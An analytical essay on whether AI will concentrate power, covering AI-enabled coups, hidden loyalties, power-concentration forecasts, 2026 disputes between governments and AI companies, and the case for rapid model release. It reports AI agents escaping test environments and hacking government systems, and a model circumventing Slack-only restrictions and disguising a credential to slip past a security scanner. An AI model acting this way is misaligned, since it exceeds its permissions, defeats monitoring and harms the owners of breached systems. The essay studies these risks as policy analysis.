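Drago and Laine suggest tracking where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. A sharp rise in the corporate share would show that a government was becoming less dependent on its people's work, even if employment remained high. This measure could still miss a case like Carvalho's self-sufficient family, whose wealth would produce hardly any taxable income.

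### Votes and law without labour

Many people have political power without working. Pensioners produce little that a government can tax, yet politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. So even if labour helped people win the vote, they wouldn't necessarily lose it as soon as they stopped working. But the example of pensioners may not apply to a democracy in which hardly anyone works, and none has existed so far. Pensioners live in societies where most adults still work, and many of those workers expect to draw a pension themselves.

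This reply adds one more cost to the inequality. In an existing democracy, an elite that wants to withdraw rights has to defeat courts, parties, a free press and officials who obey the law. Suppose that costs the equivalent of $16 billion a year in the example above. Repression then costs $24 billion and refusal costs $21 billion, so conceding at $20 billion is cheapest again. If institutions decay until defeating them costs only $10 billion, repression costs $18 billion, which is less than conceding, and rights are no longer safe. In this model, democracy can survive automation only while its institutions stay strong. The recent weakening of checks on the American presidency is a bad sign.

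Citizens would also have time to react. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose power, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. That assumption is questionable, because millions of people who had lost their jobs could still vote, and many others could still strike. They could demand taxes, limits on automation or a share of ownership before their leverage disappeared.

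It is uncertain whether they would act in time. Carvalho cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major effect on the workforce within twenty years, but only 28% expected a major effect on their own job. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies with growing profits would lobby and advertise against such limits, and that a country that adopted them on its own might fall behind others.

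### Sharing income and sharing decisions

OpenAI's April policy paper proposes a public wealth fund that would invest on citizens' behalf and give each of them a stake in AI-driven growth, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The Decoder notes that the paper also suggests higher capital gains taxes for top earners and warns that the gains from AI could become concentrated in firms like OpenAI. These measures would spread income, but a fund would share decision-making power only if it held voting shares and citizens could control how it voted, directly or through politicians they could remove.

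The proposals are also far from becoming policy. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls them "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000 to develop such ideas. Some of the critics in Goldman's article objected that OpenAI had named solutions without building the mechanisms to deliver them.

Kulveit and colleagues have a deeper objection to redistribution through the state. Governments now depend on their citizens for money. If the state collected the profits of AI and handed them out, citizens would depend on it for income, and a ruling party could threaten to cut off its opponents. Giving people shares that they own outright would help as long as the courts keep working, since a government can reduce a benefit in its next budget but has to fight owners in court to take their property.

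Anthropic was one of two companies that announced plans of their own in October. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund could give to charities or pay particular groups directly, such as workers harmed by AI. Anthropic rules out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. It had earlier committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effect on workers.

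A fund holding 5% of Anthropic could not support a population, even if the company became enormously successful. If Anthropic's yearly profit reached $1.2 trillion, or 1% of world output, the fund's share would be about $60 billion. That is around $180 a year for each American, or less than $8 for each person in the world. The fund could pay more for a time by selling its shares, and its stake may grow, but replacing wages would require taxes or a much larger transfer of ownership.

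The pledge gives outsiders no say in the company. Anthropic wholly owns the fund and will decide who benefits. A separate trust elects most of Anthropic's board. Its power comes from a special class of shares, described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). According to Anthropic, the trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. The trustees may restrain the company's pursuit of profit, but the public can't elect or remove them.

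Elon Musk promised to give one share of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer formerly called xAI, to "every kid in America" next year, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). The children would own their shares themselves, unlike the beneficiaries of Anthropic's fund. But a single share brings little income, and tens of millions of shareholders with one share each would find it very hard to act together against a controlling owner.

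Carvalho's proposal for government would instead spread decision-making but not income. He would choose some legislators and minor officials by lot from the whole population, as ancient Athens did. They would know less about policy, but he expects AI to make expertise easier to obtain and independence from a wealthy elite more valuable. The proposal still depends on AI companies obeying the legislature's laws.

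The inequality is a reason to settle such arrangements early. Anthropic made its pledge while preparing a record sale of shares and facing growing public hostility to AI (Rao, 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*). A company that needs investors, customers and political goodwill has reasons to be generous that it might later lose. The public would therefore be safer with shares or votes that nobody can easily take back than with a larger promise that depends on a board's discretion.

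## Whether a company could escape or capture its government

A tax on AI profits or a public shareholding helps citizens only while a government can make AI companies comply. A company could escape its government by becoming too powerful or too hard to replace for officials to discipline. It could also capture the government, so that officials use the state's powers on the company's behalf. Power might instead concentrate in a political leader. A president who controlled the best AI could use it to escape the courts, the legislature and the voters, while the company that built it would be only a supplier.

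### How AI could make a coup easier

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a country, even an established democracy. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to attempt this, and they name three risk factors.

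One is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader, which wouldn't refuse orders the way human soldiers and officials sometimes do. In 1973 the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left their posts rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. An AI system in their place might have obeyed. Such loyalty could arise without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, a military rushes robots into service during a crisis, having trained them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. As a result, the robots sometimes obey the head of state even when an order breaks the law.

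Even a careful developer would find this hard to settle. In a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may disagree about what is legal, and an AI system may know too little about recent events to judge who is right.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an army or a ministry while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company is best placed to arrange this, especially once AI does most of the company's research and few employees are left to notice. Because each generation of AI helps to build the next, a hidden loyalty could spread to later systems, including ones the company sells to the state.

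As of April 2025, researchers had trained models to conceal their aims, but the deception was too crude and easy to discover to be practical. Auditors can look for it by testing a model's behaviour, studying its internal workings and searching its training data. Discovery may not stay easy, because a company might refuse auditors access or have much better AI than they do.

The third factor is exclusive access to decisive abilities. Davidson and colleagues start from a projection that by 2030 the largest AI company will be able to run about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI became as efficient as the brain, the company could run between one million (10²³/10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³/10¹³) AI workers. The estimate is extremely rough, but even a million expert advisers working around the clock for one person would be far more than any political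 rival could hire.

These risk factors favour different people. Loyal AI workforces help a head of state most, since the head of state already has authority over the army and the civil service. Company leaders have no right to command soldiers, so they would need hidden loyalties more. Exclusive access would help whoever controls the leading project, which could be a head of state or a company leader.

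### Safeguards and who would enforce them

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone build hidden loyalties into AI. Independent teams would check that the training worked, and security measures would have to stop even the company's own executives from getting around them. Developers would also share their strongest systems with several independent organisations, so that no small group has them to itself.

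Governments would require these measures, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. They would also avoid merging AI development into one central project unless reducing other risks required it.

Davidson and colleagues believe that such measures could make the risk very low if work on them starts early. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these measures while seizing power. Some would be harder to remove, such as limits that a supplier enforces technically. Leaders who don't yet know which of them will become the most powerful also have a reason to restrain one another.

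That reasoning is more convincing for companies than for governments. A legislature can order a company to accept an audit, but most of the safeguards on government depend on officials enforcing rules against their own superiors. In an interview that Qureshi introduces, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report, says that checks and balances developed over centuries among people working at human speed. She doubts that they will automatically work when a leader has a vast and very fast AI workforce. Elections could continue but matter less and less, without an identifiable coup.

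### The 23% estimate

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous essay that appeared in Forethought's newsletter in November, gives the most detailed forecast of who would end up in charge. It estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and developers solve alignment.

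Heads of government play a part in most of these outcomes. Two routes contribute more than any others: an autocratic country pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI, or the leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Company leaders account for only about 8% of the risk, mainly because a company's own government can notice its growing power and step in. That reason wouldn't apply to a company partnered with the head of government, so the 8% seems to cover company leaders who act without such a partner.

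Eight percentage points is still about a third of the total, and the partnership route also needs a company, so the estimate is not very reassuring about AI companies. But it does suggest that a policy aimed only at companies would miss most of the danger.

Controlling one country also does not mean controlling the future. In the post announcing their report, Davidson and colleagues argue that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the United States, or in whichever country leads in AI, and expand from there.

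The ranges around these figures are wide, according to nonplus, who combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a forecast into parts can expose inconsistencies, but it adds no observations, and small changes in the inputs can change the result a lot. Suppose a takeover needs four steps, each with a 50% chance of success if the earlier ones succeed. The chance of all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each step has a 60% chance instead, the total is about 13%, twice as much, and no available evidence could show which estimate is right.

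The 23% assumes that superintelligence arrives and that alignment is solved. The chance of the whole sequence is therefore 23% multiplied by the chance of superintelligence and by the chance that alignment is solved if superintelligence arrives. With illustrative chances of 80% and 70%, the result is 0.23 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 13%. The table shows how the result changes under other invented assumptions.

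| Chance of superintelligence this century | Chance of solved alignment, if it arrives | Superintelligence, solved alignment and fewer than 25 people in control | The part due to company leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 13% | 4% |
| 80% | 40% | 7% | 3% |
| 95% | 90% | 20% | 7% |

The table implies that progress on alignment makes this particular danger more likely, because a small group can rely on AI to keep it in power only if the AI does what the group wants. There is still reason to solve alignment, since AI systems may otherwise take control from everyone.

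The 13% also leaves out some concentrated outcomes. It doesn't cover the 44% of cases in which the first row's condition fails. Without superintelligence, a government could still use weaker AI to entrench itself. Davidson and colleagues point out that with superintelligence but without solved alignment, a coup might succeed for a while before the AI systems turned on its leaders. A ruling class of a few thousand people whom nobody else could check would also be a concentrated outcome, but it exceeds the 25-person threshold, so it wouldn't count towards the 23%.

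### Rival estimates

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, published by the AI Futures Project in October 2025, gives a second set of numbers. Assuming AI systems don't take over themselves, team members' guesses of the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator varied tenfold, from 2% to 20%. The chance is higher if a small group taking power also counts. The 8% falls inside the 2% to 20% range, but that's weak confirmation. The AI Futures Project drew heavily on Forethought's coup report and had comments from all three of its authors, so the two estimates share much of their reasoning.

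The accompanying scenario also assumes that the chief executive is power-hungry and takes the opportunity. In *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario, no executive ended up ruling. In one ending, the AI systems escaped human control. In the other, the government partly nationalised AI in time, and the chief executive got one of several seats on an oversight committee.

One reader of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* on the forum LessWrong thought that a company's AI could do less by subtle manipulation than the scenario implies. The reader guessed that methods such as adjusting social media algorithms would multiply the odds of a takeover by ten at most, for instance from 0.1% to about 1%, so a takeover would still be unlikely. The reader had little confidence in this guess, since nobody knows how easily such methods shift political power.

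A much more pessimistic forum post, *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, gives more than a 50% chance that current trends lead to stable autocracy by default. It predicts that AI will displace workers faster than public awareness, legislation and democratic pressure can respond, based partly on a simulation in which the time to intervene runs out around 2027. It also says it is likely to be wrong in specific ways. A forecast of autocracy should be higher than a forecast of rule by fewer than 25 people because it covers more outcomes, but probably not this much higher.

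Because these estimates are so rough, the reasons behind them are more useful than the percentages. The low figure for company leaders depends on three claims: that a government would notice a company becoming too powerful, would be able to stop it, and would want to. The events of 2026 are relevant to all three claims.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic came into open conflict with the US government after seeking assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

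The courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

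Neither side has yielded, but the government is in the stronger position. It has refused Anthropic's terms and penalized the company for insisting on them. It has not shown that it can force a company to supply AI without limits, because a designation only cuts off a supplier. The Pentagon could risk losing Anthropic as a supplier because the company's rivals sell models of similar quality. If Anthropic were years ahead, the designation might hurt the military more than the company.

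The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A government worried about hidden loyalties has good reason to worry about that influence. But Davidson and colleagues also want developers to write limits into their government contracts, so that officials can't turn AI against the public. Enforcing such limits requires influence over the models. The court's reasoning therefore protects the state from a disloyal supplier but also weakens one of the few checks a supplier can place on the state.

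### The White House commitment and the Super Intelligence Force

Four days after the appeals ruling, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch, and President Trump signed it too. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the document encourages companies to adopt internal controls during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to an independent committee. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta explained that this committee is each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that breaks its promise. The Speaker of the House mentioned "consequences" but didn't say what they would be.

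In Görgen's view, the government handed authority to companies that had just failed to contain their own systems. Days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. If the government had wanted anything stricter, responding to this with voluntary promises would be a remarkable concession.

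There is little sign that the president did. In November, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Because he wanted much the same thing as the companies, their success is weak evidence that they could have prevailed against him. Supporters of binding rules lost, although one of them, Amodei, attended the lunch. Görgen reports that the day before the lunch, Amodei had given the Senate majority leader suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks.

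The intrusions are better evidence about whether governments would notice a company escaping their control. OpenAI hadn't detected its agents' visits to the two American agencies. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found them. Another OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Australia's public health system in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, through a public mailbox. A government that learns of an intrusion into its own systems months later, from the company responsible, might also be slow to learn that a company had trained a far stronger model in private.

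The president has meanwhile expanded the executive branch's role. Trump said at the time of the lunch that the Justice Department and the FBI would handle any regulatory issues, and on October 4 he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Creating the task force required no concessions from companies, but it gives responsibility for AI to an official whom the president can dismiss rather than to an independent regulator.

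American developers thus face few written rules and a growing number of officials with discretion over them. This gives companies a strong incentive to stay on good terms with the president, whatever they think of the president's plans for AI.

### The NSA and cryptography research

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government that their AI research had uncovered weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and state secrets private. The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked both companies to pause this research. A small team coordinating with the agency would do any further work, according to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

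The companies replied on December 5 in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, so if the request was reported accurately, they publicly met the agency's concern about secrecy but not its request to stop. They may have agreed to more in private.

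The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. The NSA's reported plan also carries a political risk, because a small team working with an intelligence agency would have a near-monopoly on the power to break codes. Davidson and colleagues don't want a few people to have that kind of decisive ability to themselves. Leaving the findings with two companies is hardly better, and publishing them before anyone has repaired the weaknesses could help criminals everywhere. Judges or legislators with security clearance could oversee the work without making it public, though they would need their own experts to understand it.

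### The European Union's powers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). A company with annual revenue of $81 billion, Anthropic's annualised figure, could be fined up to about $2.4 billion. That would be a serious cost, but the company could pay it. Losing access to the European market could cost it far more.

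The Commission hasn't yet tried these powers against a determined company. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the law doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research.

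Neither side has yielded on these cases so far, but the EU has retreated on other parts of the law. A July amendment postponed duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but it can't stop an American company from using the model internally or selling it to the US government.

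### When a company and a government act together

No company in these cases defeated a government determined to stop it. The US government fought Anthropic and has mostly won so far, and the companies got what they wanted from the White House because the president agreed with them. This fits the claim that governments have the means to stop a company, at least while several developers are close to the frontier and officials can switch to another supplier. If one company gained a large capability lead, officials could lose the option to switch.

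It fits less well with the idea that governments will use their power to keep AI under democratic control. The state is supposed to stand between an ambitious company and the rest of society, and that obstacle keeps the estimate for company leaders at 8%. If the head of government is the company's partner, the obstacle becomes an advantage. The company brings AI that can replace reluctant officials, and the head of government brings legal authority, an army and the power to call off investigations. Neither would need to defeat the other first. A tie between the two is therefore probably a larger danger than a company acting alone, as nonplus concludes.

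Breaking a company's hold on AI may therefore make matters worse if its powers pass to the executive branch. A reader named Linch made this point in a comment on Cotra's essay about companies that overpower nations. Linch considers partial or full nationalisation much more likely than a corporate takeover, with the executive branch controlling model releases and even the values that developers train into frontier models. Nationalising the leading developer to stop its chief executive from amassing power would give the president the same AI systems, in addition to the powers a president already has.

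Some remedies restrain both companies and governments. If an army buys AI from several suppliers, no single company can coerce it by threatening to withhold AI, and a president who wants disloyal changes has to persuade several companies to make them. If courts and legislatures have AI as good as the executive's, they can scrutinise what companies sell and how ministries use it. Cotra's proposal to make companies sell any model they use internally would help courts and legislatures get such AI, though a government could still block the sale.

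In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic tried to decide by contract whether the military could use its AI for mass surveillance, and the Pentagon insisted on deciding for itself. Many people would agree with Anthropic's limits and still object to a private company setting them, since another company might set worse ones or drop them for a better price. A legislature could instead write the same limits into law, which would bind every supplier and the president if the courts could enforce it against both.

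## The case that rapid public release makes the world safer

Rapid public release means making each new AI model available to the general public soon after its developer finishes it. Supporters argue that courts, rival companies and ordinary people could then more easily check the power of an AI developer, or of a president who uses its models, because they would have models about as good. Supporters also expect rapid release to expose faults that tests miss, let society adjust gradually, and help defenders repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

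Each argument works differently depending on whether a company sells access to a model on its own servers or publishes the weights, which it cannot take back.

### From staged release to iterative deployment

OpenAI's enthusiasm for public release grew out of an early experiment in withholding a model. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs. Worried about malicious uses, it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes how OpenAI released larger versions over the next nine months and studied the risks and benefits between releases.

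Outside researchers did some of the testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, a Cornell team asked people to rate how credible the model's text was. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72, and the full model 6.91. The small gain between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Another team showed that it could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse, and it published the full weights in November.

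OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 was partly practice for later research. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

*Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) set out OpenAI's strategy of iterative deployment, which means releasing successively stronger models so that developers and society can learn from each. OpenAI wanted to avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right". It said it would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment, such as helping malicious actors or accelerating an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits, but it gave no threshold. By then OpenAI mostly released models through its own servers, which lets a company correct mistakes after release. Each stage of the GPT-2 release had been irreversible, so OpenAI had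 to take all its precautions beforehand.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) attributed the caution over GPT-2 to an old belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who was at the company during the release, disagreed. He said that GPT-2's release was already iterative deployment and did not assume a leap (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

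In the April 2026 principles, Altman calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", though he credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. He also writes that OpenAI will err on the side of caution when uncertain and relax constraints as evidence comes in, and that it may sometimes have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". Taken literally, this puts the burden of proof where Brundage wants it, but Altman doesn't say how much evidence would be enough. GPT-2 did little harm largely because it couldn't do much, so its record can't settle that question and is weak evidence about how to release a model that can find security flaws or help design a pathogen.

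### Learning from use

The learning argument depends on three assumptions: some faults appear only when people use a model, the developer notices them, and the developer can fix them before they do serious harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides good evidence for all three. OpenAI had given some of its staff a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one experiment, they told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. But the benchmark's instructions were to post them on the public website GitHub, and the model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions to do so, where earlier models had given up. In another case, it disguised an access credential to get it past a security scanner.

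OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look harmless on its own. When OpenAI replayed some earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the ones they missed were minor.

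But this was limited internal use, which OpenAI could pause. The example supports trying a model on a small group first at least as much as it supports selling the model to everyone.

Public use does reveal rarer faults. If a fault appears once in N sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once in n sessions is

1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−n/N).

Public release can reveal rare faults that internal testing misses. If a fault appears once in a million sessions, a thousand employees who each run 20 sessions a day for 30 days would run 600,000 sessions and have a 45% chance of seeing it. If the public ran 100 million sessions a day, users would encounter it about 100 times on the first day. The public also uses models in ways that employees rarely would, including for fraud, so more internal testing can't fully replace public use. Relying on public use to find faults is reasonable when a chatbot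 sometimes gets tax rules wrong, but terrible when it sometimes helps people make a pathogen.

A model can still cause harm when it is kept from the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that companies may run internal systems with fewer safeguards and discover problems only after something fails. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that companies often make real improvements once the public can see a problem, and that internal use removes this public pressure.

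Developers learn most from models on their own servers, where they can study failures and correct the model for every user at once. Open weights let people use a model without sharing data with anyone else, which the NTIA, a US government agency, counts as a benefit. But that privacy also stops the developer from seeing what goes wrong, and the developer couldn't repair users' copies anyway. Open weights do, however, let independent researchers study a model's inner workings. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise in which large labs must publish small "analog" models, trained in similar ways to their biggest models and distilled from them. Outsiders could examine these for faults, though they would miss any that appear only at full size.

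### Adjusting in small steps

Altman and Pachocki compare AI with the car, which became broadly beneficial only because societies introduced seatbelts, driving licences, traffic laws and crash tests. In its 2023 plan, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition gives people time to experience AI's benefits and drawbacks, and governments time to regulate, while the stakes are still low. This works only if each step is fairly small and what people learn from it prepares them for the next.

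The history of the car supports the claim that societies adapt, but it also suggests that they adapt slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that people have had over a century to develop standards for transport safety. In the early decades of motoring, manufacturers weren't considered responsible for safety at all.

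Frequent releases make each step smaller without slowing overall progress. Suppose AI improves by 12 units a year and society can adapt to four. If developers release a model every month, society will be about eight units behind after a year. If they release nothing until the end of the year, it will be 12 behind. Frequent release is better because people can start adapting sooner, but only slower development or faster adaptation would close the remaining gap.

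The changes between releases may not stay small. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and differ only slightly, and he wasn't convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little. In an intelligence explosion, even two models released a month apart might differ enormously. Rapid release could also speed up AI progress by intensifying the race between developers.

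A supporter of rapid release can reply that holding models back doesn't stop companies from building them, so secrecy only makes the eventual shock bigger. I have found no good answer to this from anyone who wants secrecy without slower development.

The reply is a much weaker argument against slowing development itself, which Altman and Pachocki want the world to be able to do when safety work falls behind.

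A company can reverse a release that goes badly if the model runs only on its own servers. Publishing the weights makes the release permanent, but it also gives users something stable to adapt to.

### Defence and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case that wide access helps defenders. Software developers have long used fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail. Fuzzers and similar tools find flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Attackers could use them too, but these tools became central to defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. Google has since added language models to its own fuzzing tools.

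Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, but a good spam filter can stop a fraudulent email whoever wrote it. They therefore favour resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, over "nonproliferation", which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI. Such limits fail badly if the weights leak. They also reduce competition. If everyone relies on the same few models, one flaw can affect everyone, much as worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s.

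A 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argues that restrictions gain a few months at most, because open-weight models and rival countries catch up. It acknowledges that a delay could help defenders prepare, and it predicts a rough transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. It calls on governments to pay for security testing, reward people who report flaws, and screen synthetic biology orders. It suggests that the US government has neglected such work because it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can act alone to restrict a few companies.

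Access to a good model helps a defender find flaws, but someone still has to repair them. Suppose a defender needs r days to find and repair a flaw, attackers need a days to exploit it, and defenders get the model h days before everyone else. The system is then exposed for

r − a − h days,

or not at all if the result is zero or less. A software company that needs 20 days, facing attackers who need 10, is exposed for 10 days if everyone gets the model at once. A 30-day head start removes the danger. A hospital that needs 200 days is exposed for 190 days without the head start and 160 with it, so it would gain more from money and staff to install updates faster. These invented numbers support Narayanan and Kapoor's call for resilience, but they also favour giving defenders the model first, as Anthropic did with its hacking-capable Mythos model in 2026, over releasing it to everyone immediately.

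Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than updating software. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can intervene at those points. That is true, but those controls have to be in place before the models spread.

The case made in "AI as Normal Technology" also depends on AI remaining what the paper calls a normal technology. The paper concedes that promoting open models and competition could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. It recommends promoting them anyway, cautiously, while preparing to change course.

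A company that runs a model on its own servers can give vetted defenders fuller access and block everyone else, but its safeguards sometimes stop legitimate work. Safety researchers commenting on *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 forum post, complained that safeguards against hacking had seriously obstructed their research. Open weights let a bank search its own code for flaws without asking permission or showing the code to anyone. They also let a criminal remove the model's refusals and search the same bank's systems without being monitored.

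### Cotra's rule against secret models

If everyone has nearly the best model, no developer can use a much better secret one against the rest. How well this works depends partly on how long developers keep their models to themselves. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues (*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*) note that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

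*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that 20 interviewees clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only 20% expected public release. One interviewee thought companies would use their largest models only to train the cheaper ones they sell, partly because selling the large ones would let rivals distil them.

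A constant delay in release matters more as progress accelerates, as does a constant lead over rivals. *Model access for third-parties* illustrates this with figures from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The last column divides the speed-up from the best internal model by the speed-up from a model three months older.

| Projected date | Speed-up of software research, best internal model | Speed-up, model three months older | Insiders' advantage |
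|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | about 2 times | 1.4 times |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 9 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 20 times |

These projections come from a scenario with very fast progress. According to the post, they also likely overstate the gap, because AI will probably speed up much of outsiders' work less than it speeds up software research.

Cotra would require companies to sell anyone access to any model they use internally. No company could then be the only one with a vast superhuman AI workforce to design weapons or extend its lead in AI, because rivals, auditors and armies could use the same models. The rule would not protect these buyers from a model with hidden loyalties, since they would be using that model too. Cotra therefore also wants companies to train models to obey the law.

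She says that a third party would have to verify compliance, but doesn't say who. Inspectors would need to know which models employees use and whether customers get the same ones. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race?* proposes a narrower rule, under which companies would have to offer their internal models to researchers at rival labs. It warns that companies might supply weakened versions or charge absurd prices, and that the US government currently lacks the technical capacity to check. Still, inspecting access to a finished model is easier than monitoring every experiment. According to the essay, the rule would probably make automating AI research less attractive, since rivals would share the benefit, but would also speed up overall progress at first by helping lagging companies catch up.

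Internal use is also hard to define. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies a blurry boundary in current rules between "research", which is exempt, and "deployment", which is regulated. Cotra's rule would need to draw a similar line. If it had applied from the first day that staff used OpenAI's long-running model, the company would have had to sell the model before discovering that it evaded restrictions. An exemption for testing would solve this, but companies could stretch the testing period, and during very fast progress even a few weeks would be a long time.

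The main drawback of rapid public release is misuse, because criminals and hostile governments would get access too. Companies could add safeguards to the version they sell, but then insiders could do things that customers could not. According to *AI #132 Part 2*, Brundage predicts that gaps in capability will come increasingly from such restrictions, and from how much computing a model may do per request, rather than from big differences between the underlying models. Selling only to vetted buyers, such as courts, independent evaluators and rival developers, would reduce misuse, but whoever vetted the buyers would gain power over everyone else's access.

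Cotra's rule would not require companies to publish weights. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would keep weights locked inside monitored data centres but let members of the public buy the same access to frontier research that the companies' own researchers have, with logs of high-risk uses. The plan assumes a verified agreement between the United States and China, and no such agreement exists.

### Who controls the counterweight

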